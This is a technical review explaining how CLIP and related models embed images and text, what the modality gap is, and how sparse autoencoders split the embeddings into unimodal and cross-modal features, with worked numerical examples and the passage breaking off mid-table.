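# Unimodal and Cross-Modal Features in Sparse Dictionaries of CLIP Embeddings

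## How CLIP embeds images and text, and how a sparse dictionary takes the embeddings apart

CLIP, short for contrastive language-image pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the text describes the image. Each list is called an embedding, and because all the lists have the same length, we can treat them as points in a single space shared by images and text.

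Nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers in an embedding, so we have to take the embedding apart to find out what information it contains. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on embeddings from four models of this family and found that almost every dictionary direction responds to either images or text and hardly at all to the other. Explaining why this is odd requires some technical background.

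### Two encoders, one space

CLIP's two networks share no weights. The image encoder is either a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a Transformer. Each encoder ends in its own matrix, which maps its output to a shared number of dimensions that depends on the size of the model. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) gives 512 for CLIP-ViT-B/32 and 768 for the larger CLIP-ViT-L/14. The last step divides each embedding by its length, so all embeddings have length 1 and differ only in direction.

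The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

Only the training objective connects the two networks. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained CLIP to match each text to its image within a batch. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, but three are enough to show how this works. For photos of a zebra, a bus and a plate of pasta, each with its caption, the nine cosine similarities between photos and captions might be as follows at some point in training (the numbers are invented).

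| | "a zebra in tall grass" | "a red bus" | "a plate of pasta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| zebra photo | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| bus photo | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| pasta photo | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal. The contrastive loss treats each row as a multiple-choice question: multiply the similarities by a scale $t$, exponentiate them, and see what share of the total goes to the right caption. With $t = 10$ the zebra row becomes 20.1, 2.7 and 1.6, so the right caption gets 82 percent, and the penalty is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. The same sum down the first column, where the zebra caption has three photos to choose from, gives 80 percent and a penalty of 0.23. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the average over a batch of $N$ pairs, with $x_i$ for the image embeddings and $y_i$ for the text embeddings:

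$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Training adjusts both encoders to raise the diagonal entries relative to the others. It also adjusts $t$, which in CLIP starts at about 14 and cannot exceed 100.

Adding 0.5 to all nine similarities leaves the loss unchanged, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator of each fraction. The loss depends only on differences between similarities within a row or column. A photo and its caption can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.30, an angle of about 73 degrees, and still be matched correctly as long as the wrong captions score lower. With $t$ at 100, the difference between 0.30 and 0.10 favours the right caption by about 485 million to one.

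The trained model can classify images without further training. It embeds the image and a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a zebra.", then picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the image. The best CLIP model reached 76.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

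### CLIP's relatives

Four other models recur in the research on dictionaries, and OpenCLIP is the closest to the original CLIP. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) kept CLIP's architectures and nearly all of its training recipe, but used open code and up to two billion image-text pairs from LAION, a public collection. They found that scale improves classification more for OpenAI's models and retrieval more for OpenCLIP's, and they attribute this difference to the training data.

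Zhai and colleagues introduced SigLIP, whose loss treats every cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question, rather than each row and column as one multiple-choice question. The batch above therefore yields nine decisions, three yes and six no. The model computes the log-odds of a match by multiplying each cosine by a learned scale and adding a learned offset. The offset starts at −10 because non-matches far outnumber matches in a batch of thousands. It can also absorb a constant shift in all the similarities, so, as in CLIP, matched pairs do not have to coincide.

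SigLIP2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sigmoid loss and adds a text decoder, attached to the image encoder, that learns to write captions and locate the regions they describe. The last fifth of training adds two objectives that use only images. The encoder is trained to match its features for a small crop to those for the whole image, and to predict the features of masked patches. The training data cover 109 languages, but 90 percent of the image-text pairs come from English web pages.

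Apple's AIMv2 was trained differently from the other models. Fini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders*, pretrained its image encoder together with a decoder that predicts the next image patch and then the next word of the caption. This stage has no separate text encoder and never compares image embeddings with text embeddings. They added a text encoder afterwards, using a method that Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021) devised in *LiT* for any pretrained image model. The method freezes the image encoder and trains a text encoder to match it with the ordinary contrastive loss, which makes the text embeddings comparable with the image embeddings. Fini and colleagues used 3 billion pairs for this step, after 12 billion in pretraining, and got 77.0 percent on ImageNet by the zero-shot procedure described above. The released checkpoint,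 Apple's *aimv2-large-patch14-224-lit*, takes an image and a list of captions and returns match scores, as CLIP does.

### Embeddings as sums of directions

The usual reason to expect that a list of 512 numbers can be split into meaningful parts is the linear representation hypothesis. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes it as the idea that a network represents a high-level concept as a direction in its space. A whole representation is then roughly a weighted sum of such directions. The embedding of the zebra photo, for example, would combine a "striped animal" direction, a "grass" direction and a few others, each with its own weight.

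Most of the evidence that models represent meaning along directions comes from language models. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found linear representations of place and time, and Marks and Tegmark, who found a direction that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. For CLIP-style models, Papadimitriou and colleagues point to zero-shot classification, which takes dot products with directions that stand for classes. This could hardly work if meaning were not laid out along directions to some extent.

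The linear representation hypothesis remains unproven. Researchers have found features in language models that need more than one dimension, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Another difficulty is that a 512-dimensional space has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and there are more than 512 concepts to represent. Superposition is the proposed solution, in which networks use directions that are almost perpendicular. Many such directions exist, since two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Concepts then interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays tolerable if only a few are present at once. A dictionary for such a space therefore needs many more directions than the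 space has dimensions, and each embedding should use only a few of them.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

An SAE learns such a dictionary from examples, without labels. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

Here $x$ is the embedding and $b$ is a learned bias, a fixed vector that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end, so that the dictionary doesn't need directions for what all embeddings have in common. Papadimitriou and colleagues omit this vector, so their dictionary has to represent the common part too. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature in the dictionary a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result, $z$, is the sparse code, and its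 nonzero entries are the feature activations. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its activation and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both matrices and the bias to minimize the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$.

Suppose, in a toy example with five dimensions and six features, that the zebra photo has the embedding (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), whose squares add up to 1, and that the bias is zero. Five features point along the five axes and are labelled "striped animal", "grass", "daylight", "fence" and "dust". The sixth, "football pitch", points along (0, 0.6, 0, 0, −0.8), which overlaps with "grass". If the encoder takes dot products with these directions, the six scores are 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.22. With $k = 2$, only "striped animal" and "grass" are kept, so the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.5, 0, 0,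 0) and the squared error is 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.11. With $k = 3$, "daylight" is kept too and the error drops to 0.02. The photo contains no football pitch, and that feature scores 0.22 only because its direction overlaps with "grass". The selection step removes it in both cases. In a real SAE, people label the features after training, by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and guessing what they have in common.

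TopK gives every input the same number of active features, however simple or complex the image. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) let this number vary in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. Their method pools the feature scores from a batch of $n$ inputs and keeps the $n \times k$ largest, so each input has $k$ active features only on average. On language-model activations, some inputs had a single active feature and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooling so that the code for one input doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Papadimitriou and colleagues compared five ways of learning a dictionary and chose BatchTopK, which gave slightly better reconstructions than the others for the same number of active features. When a batch contains both photos and captions, the $n \times k$ largest scores are selected from both together.

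They measured reconstruction with R-squared, which compares the SAE's error with that of a baseline that always returns the average embedding. A perfect reconstruction has an R-squared of 1. For embeddings of length 1, the baseline's mean squared error is 1 minus the squared length of the average embedding. If that length is 0.6, the baseline error is 0.64, and an SAE with a mean squared error of 0.11 has an R-squared of 1 − 0.11/0.64, or about 0.83. A high R-squared does not show that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every embedding perfectly by giving each one its own direction, and such a dictionary would have no structure.

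Large dictionaries also have many dead features, which never activate. In their work on language models, Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90 percent were dead without countermeasures. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead features on the error left by the live ones. With these changes, only 7 percent of the 16 million features in their largest SAE were dead. Some features that are counted as dead do fire, but very rarely. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found such features in tests on synthetic data, in BatchTopK SAEs with few active features per input, despite the auxiliary loss.

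Papadimitriou and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries on 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. In their SigLIP2 dictionaries of 4,096 features, about 512 features carry 99 percent of the energy (here, the mean activation), and the other 3,500 or so carry the remaining 1 percent. Whether a claim about "most features" is true can therefore depend on whether a low-energy feature, such as one for yaks, counts as much as a high-energy one, such as one for red.

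### Should a zebra and "a zebra" share features?

An SAE's encoder scores an embedding for each feature by taking its dot product with a fixed direction. If a photo of a zebra and the words "a zebra" have nearly the same embedding, they must get nearly the same score for every feature, because the two scores for a direction of length 1 cannot differ by more than the distance between the embeddings. Apart from borderline cases, the same features should then be selected for both, so we would expect to find a zebra feature that fires for the photo and the words.

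In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) call a dictionary split if an image and a text never have an active feature in common, even when the text describes the image. They want images and text to share features so that when someone strengthens a concept in a text embedding, the change shows in the images that the embedding retrieves or helps to generate. This is harder if the concept has separate features for text and images.

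That expectation depends on how close the two embeddings are. At a cosine of 0.95, two embeddings of length 1 are 0.32 apart, and their scores have to be fairly similar. At 0.30, the value for the zebra pair in the table, they are 1.18 apart, which is more than the distance from either to the origin, and the limit on the scores rules out very little. The contrastive loss can be low at either cosine, and in practice image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, which researchers call the modality gap. Unimodal features fire almost only for images or almost only for text. Do they reflect how CLIP-style models store what a photo and its caption have in common, or do they result from how sparse autoencoders learn and select their features? And how, if at all, are they related to the modality gap?

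## The modality gap: what was known from 2022 to 2025

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the modality gap its name and its usual measure. They ran 5,000 captioned photos from COCO through CLIP, averaged the image embeddings, averaged the text embeddings, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

The length of this vector is the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean caption embedding. For CLIP it was 0.82, and the maximum possible is 2 because the embeddings have length 1. In two-dimensional plots, the photos and captions formed two clouds that did not overlap. Models that pair text with videos, medical images or amino-acid sequences showed the same separation.

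The squared distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding equals the average cosine between two images, plus the average cosine between two texts, minus twice the average cosine between an image and a text. With invented averages of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.16, the squared distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.68, and the distance is 0.82. This gap doesn't depend on which caption belongs to which photo, so shuffling the captions leaves it at 0.82.

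### Two cones before training starts

Liang and colleagues found a gap even in models with random weights. They traced it to the tendency of a deep network's outputs to cluster around one direction, which they call the cone effect. In trained CLIP, the average cosine was 0.47 between two photos and 0.51 between two captions, compared with about 0 for random directions in a space of this size. The averages were even higher in untrained networks, at 0.72 for an image transformer, 0.67 for a text transformer and 0.99 for a ResNet. The ResNet's average stayed above 0.99 when they fed it random noise instead of photos, so the data cannot be the cause of the clustering.

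Much of the effect comes from the nonlinear steps between layers. One common step, ReLU, sets every negative number to zero. If two perpendicular vectors enter a wide layer with random weights and no bias, they are still almost perpendicular after the multiplication. ReLU then leaves only zeros and positive numbers, so the two vectors cannot point in opposite directions, and their cosine rises to about 0.32. A second layer raises it to 0.49 and a third to 0.60. Liang and colleagues proved that a random layer of this kind, even with biases, very probably raises the cosine between any two inputs that are not already too close.

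The direction of the cone depends on the starting weights. Twenty-five different initializations of the same architecture, given the same data, produced 25 separate cones. CLIP's two encoders start from different weights, so image and text embeddings are in different places when training begins.

### What the loss does with the gap

One might expect training to pull the cones together. To see why it doesn't, Liang and colleagues moved the embeddings of trained CLIP along $\Delta$, images one way and texts the other, and rescaled each to length 1:

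$$x'=\frac{x-\lambda\Delta}{\|x-\lambda\Delta\|},\qquad y'=\frac{y+\lambda\Delta}{\|y+\lambda\Delta\|}$$

They recomputed the contrastive loss for each value of $\lambda$. The result depended on the temperature, which is the inverse of the scale $t$ in the loss. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01 ($t = 100$), the loss was lowest with no shift and rose as the clouds approached each other. At higher temperatures this rise gradually disappeared, and closing the gap lowered the loss.

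Training had already minimized this loss, so a minimum near the starting point is not very surprising. The training runs in the same paper are better evidence. When CLIP was fine-tuned at six temperatures from 0.01 to 1, the gap was smaller at each higher temperature, and it mostly or wholly closed at 0.1 and above. Comparing two more models, trained from scratch at 0.01, separates the effect of the starting weights from that of the loss. In an ordinary model, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, the text embeddings were rotated onto the image embeddings before training, and the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. So the loss creates a gap even when there is almost none at the start, and the starting cones make it wider.

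The number of embedding dimensions hardly affected the size of the gap. Four small models with 64, 128, 256 and 512 dimensions, trained on three million image-text pairs, had gaps of 0.35, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.35. These are less than half of CLIP's 0.82, which suggests that the size of a gap depends as much on the data and the training recipe as on the contrastive objective.

### Shifting the clouds and measuring accuracy

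Liang and colleagues used the same shift to run the first test of whether the gap harms CLIP. For each of five classification tasks, they varied the distance between the clouds and recorded the best score, measured as accuracy in percent or, for the memes, as area under the ROC curve times 100.

| Task | No shift | Best shift | Gap at the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | 90.13 | 90.81 | wider |
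| CIFAR-100, a hundred kinds | 66.58 | 67.37 | narrower |
| EuroSAT, satellite photos | 54.10 | 56.45 | narrower |
| SVHN, house numbers | 53.89 | 53.96 | wider |
| HatefulMemes | 58.00 | 58.11 | wider |

No shift was one of the options, so the best shift could not do worse. The gains are under one point on every task except EuroSAT, and whether widening or narrowing the gap helps depends on the task. On FairFace, a set of portraits, accuracy fell from 58.2 percent to 56.0 percent when the gap was narrowed almost to zero (0.07), and to 40.8 percent when it was widened to 1.29. A moderate widening to 0.97 lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and reduced the share of portraits that CLIP labelled as criminals or animals. Liang and colleagues concluded that it is unclear whether a model should have no gap.

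### Slow closing and mismatched pairs

The cones explain the initial gap, but the rotated model shows that training can produce a gap without them. In *Towards understanding the modality gap in CLIP*, Shi, Welle and colleagues (2023) used proof-of-concept experiments to argue against the cone account and linked the gap to local minima of the loss, where no small change to the embeddings lowers the loss, although a better arrangement exists elsewhere.

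Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, gave a mathematical account of how the gap changes during training. They model it as one extra coordinate, which is $\gamma$ for every image and $-\gamma$ for every text. The other coordinates hold the content, $h_i$ for image $i$ and $k_j$ for text $j$, shrunk so that the whole embedding keeps length 1. The cosine similarity is then

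$$x_i\cdot y_j=(1-\gamma^2)\,h_i\cdot k_j-\gamma^2.$$

The last term is the same for every image and text, so it drops out of the contrastive loss. The gap affects the loss only through the factor $1-\gamma^2$, which multiplies the scale $t$. For a distance of 0.82, $\gamma$ is about 0.41 and the factor is 0.83. Removing a gap of this size would have the same effect on the loss as raising $t$ by 20 percent.

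This accounts for two phases of training. At the start, most photos are closer to some other caption than to their own. While most matches are wrong, large differences between scores raise the loss, so increasing $\gamma$ lowers the loss by shrinking those differences. In all 100 random starts, the gap grew over the first ten steps, by about 0.15 on average. Once the matches are right, larger differences lower the loss. Training can enlarge them by reducing $\gamma$ or raising $t$, and Yaras and colleagues proved that $t$ rises so much faster than $\gamma$ falls that $\gamma$ hardly changes. The gap shrinks no faster than one over the square of the logarithm of training time. At that rate, the gap after a million steps is still a quarter of what it was after a thousand.

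A run of 10,000 steps on 2,048 COCO pairs followed the predicted curve. The proof assumes that every pair stays correctly matched and that $t$ can grow without limit, whereas CLIP caps $t$ at 100. The proof explains why the gap closes slowly, but it is less informative about the gap's final size in CLIP.

Some mismatches never go away, because captions can be wrong and photos can be nearly alike. Liang and colleagues simulated such mismatches with six pairs of points on a sphere. At low temperature, the loss had a barrier against closing the gap only when they swapped two of the pairs.

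If a falling temperature keeps the gap open, holding the temperature high should close it. Yaras and colleagues trained small CLIP models on COCO and measured a gap of 0.294 with the usual learned temperature, 0.122 with the temperature fixed at 0.04, and 0.019 with it fixed at 0.1. Across their variants, models with smaller gaps were better at retrieving captions for images and images for captions. Zero-shot classification performance tracked uniformity, a measure of how evenly the embeddings spread over the sphere, rather than the size of the gap.

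### A gap between two image encoders

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, tested whether a modality gap requires two modalities. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, moved the two sets of embeddings together, and then trained the encoders on pairs of identical photos. This removed the difference in modality, the separate starting positions and the wrong captions. They used only 2,048 photos so that they could train until the loss reached zero.

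During training, the distance between the means grew only from 0.00 to 0.06. But a linear classifier, which draws one flat boundary through the space, went from chance to 100 percent accuracy at identifying which encoder an embedding came from. Fahim and colleagues concluded that the contrastive loss creates the gap and proposed calling it the contrastive gap.

They attribute the gap to low uniformity in a high-dimensional space, where the embeddings fill only a small part of the sphere, so the image and text sets can stay separate. In three dimensions, training on 1,000 COCO pairs closed the gap completely. When they gave pretrained CLIP a new final projection with 32, 64 or 128 dimensions and fine-tuned it, the distance between the image and text means was 0.10, 0.31 and 0.66, respectively.

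This conflicts with the flat 0.34 to 0.35 that Liang and colleagues found, but the setups differ a lot. Liang and colleagues trained whole models from scratch on three million pairs, while Fahim and colleagues replaced one layer and fine-tuned for nine epochs on COCO at a fixed temperature of 0.01. Neither experiment shows how the number of dimensions affects the gap in CLIP at full scale.

Fahim and colleagues then added terms to the loss that spread the embeddings out and pull matched pairs together. At 128 dimensions, the distance fell from 0.66 to 0.08 and the linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 73 percent. Retrieval stayed about the same, and zero-shot classification improved somewhat, for example from 42 to 48 percent on Caltech101, a set of object photos. Yaras and colleagues saw roughly the opposite. Both groups changed more than the gap, so neither can attribute its results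 to the gap alone.

### Distance, separability and mismatch

"The gap" can mean different things. The means can be only 0.06 apart while the modalities are perfectly separable. In the 32-dimensional model above, the means were farther apart, at 0.10, yet the classifier was only 78 percent accurate. Three measures recur in this research, and a change in one may not change the others.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value when there is no gap | What it leaves out |
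|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | length of $\Delta$ | 0 | spread, shape and pairing |
| Linear separability | accuracy of a linear classifier that sorts embeddings into images and texts | 50 percent | how far apart the clouds are |
| Mismatch of distributions | compare the whole clouds: spread, shape, neighbours | the clouds coincide | no single agreed number |

Image and text embeddings can have the same mean and still be distributed differently. For example, if images varied only from left to right and texts only up and down, the embeddings would form a cross, with both means at its center. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) subtracted from each embedding the mean of its own modality, which sets the distance between means to zero. They tested 23 combinations of a CLIP or SigLIP encoder with a dataset, and the image and text distributions still differed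 in 21 of them.

A class's nearest neighbours also differ between images and texts. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) averaged the embeddings for each class, once over images and once over texts, and each time ranked the other classes by how close they were. They then measured the share of pairs of classes that the two rankings put in opposite order. For CLIP, this share was 34 percent on CIFAR-10, but about 50 percent on CIFAR-100 and on three sets of 100 ImageNet classes. Two random rankings would also disagree on about 50 percent of pairs.

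CLIP also has trouble matching images to texts by which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, trained linear classifiers to read an object's attribute from CLIP embeddings of scenes with two objects. On their own synthetic dataset, the classifiers reached 95 percent accuracy for images and 100 percent for texts. Yet when CLIP was given a picture and two captions that were identical except for swapped attributes, it chose the right caption only half the time. Adding the same vector to every text embedding cannot fix this, because it changes both captions' dot products with the picture by the same amount. Koishigarina and colleagues improved the matching with a linear map, which can rotate and stretch the text embeddings.

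### Captions that leave things out

Schrodi and colleagues proposed a different cause for the gap, information imbalance. A photo of a zebra shows many details, such as the grass, the light and the number of stripes, but its caption mentions only one or two. The image encoder has no access to the caption, so it does best by encoding what captions usually mention, which limits how closely a photo can match its own caption. Once matching pairs reach that limit, the loss can fall further only by pushing mismatched pairs apart. Because CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, this pushes the two modalities apart.

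They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits with five further attributes, such as colour and thickness. The images always varied in all five, while the captions named the digit and one to five of the attributes. The gap was smaller when the captions named more attributes. With complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the starting cones are the main cause. They also trained CLIP on 12 million web images with whole, half or quarter captions, and fuller captions again gave a smaller gap.

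If the explanation is right, filtering out poor image-text pairs should also reduce the gap. It did, but the effect on the distance between means was much weaker for large datasets. The most effective filter reduced the distance on COCO from 0.733 to 0.346 with the smallest pool of training data, but only from 0.875 to 0.849 with the largest.

Schrodi and colleagues repeated Fahim and colleagues' experiment, in which two image encoders saw identical photos but their embeddings still ended up apart. They started both encoders from the same weights and found nearly the same distance, 0.058. When they cropped one photo of each pair half of the time, so that it held less information, the distance rose to 0.265. The contrastive loss alone thus leaves a small gap, and missing information makes it several times larger. The rerun did not measure linear separability, so it does not challenge the earlier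 finding that a classifier could separate the two encoders perfectly.

Information imbalance also fits the temperature results. When captions are vague, several could plausibly belong to the same photo, and the model does better if its scores are less sharp. It can make them less sharp by lowering $t$ or, as the formula of Yaras and colleagues implies, by widening the gap. Schrodi and colleagues took a model trained on whole captions and fine-tuned it on quarter captions, once with a learnable temperature and once with a frozen one. Both models ended up with similarly uncertain scores, but the gap widened considerably more in the one with the frozen temperature.

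None of these explanations has replaced the others. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) still lists initialization, the contrastive loss, mismatched pairs, temperature, insufficient training and information imbalance as rival explanations, but they are partly compatible. The cones set the initial distance, early mismatches widen it, and a rising $t$ slows the later narrowing, while vague captions make it useful to keep a gap. The cone effect has the weakest support as a sufficient cause, because gaps appear without it and can close even when it is present.

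### One offset and several ways to remove it

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) reports that the difference between matching image and text embeddings is close to one constant vector, particularly when averaged over a class. This vector is perpendicular to the directions along which image embeddings differ from each other and to those along which text embeddings differ from each other. So a classifier trained on image embeddings should also work on text embeddings once we add the constant vector.

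In CLIP, a few coordinates account for most of the difference between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding. Schrodi and colleagues found that the two means were nearly equal in most coordinates and far apart in a few, and that two coordinates were enough to separate images from texts perfectly. Sharma and Saxena took the direction along which the image and text embeddings together vary most, and found that it accounted for 94.4 to 99.9 percent of the squared distance between the means. The difference between the means, which is a single vector, therefore points in nearly the same direction as the main variation in the whole space.

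When Schrodi and colleagues set the coordinates responsible for the gap to zero one after another, the gap closed gradually, but retrieval dropped sharply and recovered only in part. The deleted coordinates were among the largest, so rescaling the remainder to length 1 changed which texts were closest to an image. Schrodi and colleagues also compared 98 pretrained models and found that those with larger gaps did slightly better, probably because bigger models tend to have larger gaps and perform better. Among models trained on the same data, a smaller gap correlated with better performance in seven of ten comparisons, though most of these correlations were not statistically significant. For these comparisons, they measured the gap as the distance between matched pairs divided by the sum of that distance and the typical distance within a modality.

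Sharma and Saxena compared four operations on three tasks and showed that the effect of closing the gap depends on both the method and the task. Ordinary retrieval ranks only texts for an image query, or only images for a text query. Mixed retrieval ranks images and texts in one list, and the right answer is the query's partner in the other modality. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, and both retrieval scores run from 0 to 1.

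| Operation | Zero-shot accuracy | Ordinary retrieval | Mixed retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average position along the gap direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the gap direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete the gap direction, then rescale to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's full mean, then rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

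Mixed retrieval gains the most from closing the gap because the gap makes it fail almost completely. In a larger set of tests, unmodified embeddings scored 0.0002, since an image query ranked almost every other image above its own caption. Deleting the gap direction raised the score to 0.216. In classification, the class names lie at different distances along the gap direction, so moving the image embedding adds a different amount to each class's score. The shift changed 27 percent of the predictions, turning 7.8 percent of all answers from right to wrong and 5.8 percent from wrong to right. A study that reports only one task and one operation can therefore find that closing the gap helps or that it hurts. In February 2026, other researchers closed the gap differently, by removing unimodal features.

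Some researchers think part of the gap is worth keeping. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2023 that perfect alignment may make a model lose the information exclusive to each modality, according to a summary by Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*. Restrepo and colleagues shifted image and text embeddings toward each other by varying amounts, much as in 2022, and trained linear classifiers on each image embedding joined to its text embedding. They tested two general and two medical models on eight datasets, four of them medical. Partially closing the gap improved the classifiers throughout. Closing it fully was sometimes slightly worse than closing it partially, mainly for the medical models on two sets of retinal photos, which Restrepo and colleagues attribute to lost modality-specific information.

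A shift loses no information, though, because anyone who knows $\Delta$ and the amount of the shift can undo the shift and the rescaling to recover the original embedding exactly. The information may just be harder for the classifier to use. The argument is stronger against training a model to make matched embeddings coincide. If every photo had to have the same embedding as its caption, two different photos with the same caption would have the same embedding, and the image embeddings would lose whatever the caption left out.

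## The first counts of unimodal features, February to April 2025

An early dictionary for CLIP dealt with the modality gap by removing it in advance. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, described each image embedding as a weighted sum of words. They took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of the LAION-400M dataset, left out near-duplicates, and embedded each entry with CLIP's text encoder. With these word embeddings as the columns of a matrix $C$, they looked for the weights $w$ that best reproduce an image embedding $z$:

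$$\min_{w}\;\|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\sum_i w_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes the weights, which drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An image typically ends up with 5 to 20 words. Photos of digital clocks, for example, get "lcd display" and "countdown".

This cannot work while the gap is in place. In the model of Yaras and colleagues, every image has the value 0.41 on one coordinate and every text has −0.41. Any sum of texts with positive weights is negative on that coordinate, so no such combination of words can reproduce an image. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtracted the average COCO image embedding from each image and the average word embedding from each word, then rescaled them to length 1. Without this step, the method did worse on all three of their measures: zero-shot accuracy, cosine similarity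 with the original embedding, and how close the chosen words came to those in human captions.

The words preserved much of CLIP's classification accuracy, but the rebuilt embeddings were often no closer to the originals than those built from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because CLIP also encodes things that are not concepts, such as lighting or camera angle, which their words leave out. A dictionary like this cannot reveal a feature that exists only for images, since every direction in it comes from the text encoder. For comparison, Bhalla and colleagues also learned dictionaries from data, but they learned separate ones for images and captions, which rules out shared features. To count unimodal features, we need a single dictionary learned from both image and caption embeddings.

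### One autoencoder for images and captions

In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained such a dictionary on OpenAI's CLIP-ViT-B/32. Their TopK SAE had 1,024 features and learned to reconstruct both image and text embeddings. As in the standard design, it subtracted a learned bias vector, and it used the same vector for images and texts. This shifted both sets of embeddings equally and left in place the gap between them, which SpLiCE had removed.

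They compared its features with three other sets. Two were the raw coordinates of CLIP and of DeCLIP, a CLIP variant also trained to compare images with images and texts with texts. The third came from a small network with non-negative outputs, which they trained on top of CLIP with a contrastive loss.

To decide which modality a feature belongs to, Yan and colleagues took $m$ matching image-text pairs and computed a modality dominance score. With $a_{ik}$ for the activation of feature $k$ on image $i$, and $b_{ik}$ for its activation on the matching text, the score is

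$$R(k)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{a_{ik}}{a_{ik}+b_{ik}}.$$

If a feature has an activation of 0.6 for a photo and 0.2 for its caption, the pair contributes 0.75. A feature that fires only for images should score 1, and one that fires only for texts should score 0.

The fraction is undefined when neither the photo nor the caption activates the feature, which is the usual case in a sparse code. The formula does not specify how to treat these pairs. For a feature that fires for one photo in a hundred and never for a caption, skipping the empty pairs gives a score of 1, while counting them as zero gives 0.01.

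Yan and colleagues then sorted the features into three groups. A feature is image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for all features, text-dominant if it is more than one standard deviation below, and cross-modal if it lies in between. They say most features are cross-modal but do not give totals for the three groups. In their histograms, the scores for raw CLIP lean toward text, with a long tail toward images, while those for the SAE features are more evenly balanced between the two.

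Totals would not have been very informative anyway, because the cut-offs change with the scores. The example below applies the rule to three invented dictionaries, each with an average score of 0.5.

| Scores in the dictionary | Standard deviation | Cut-offs | Share called cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|
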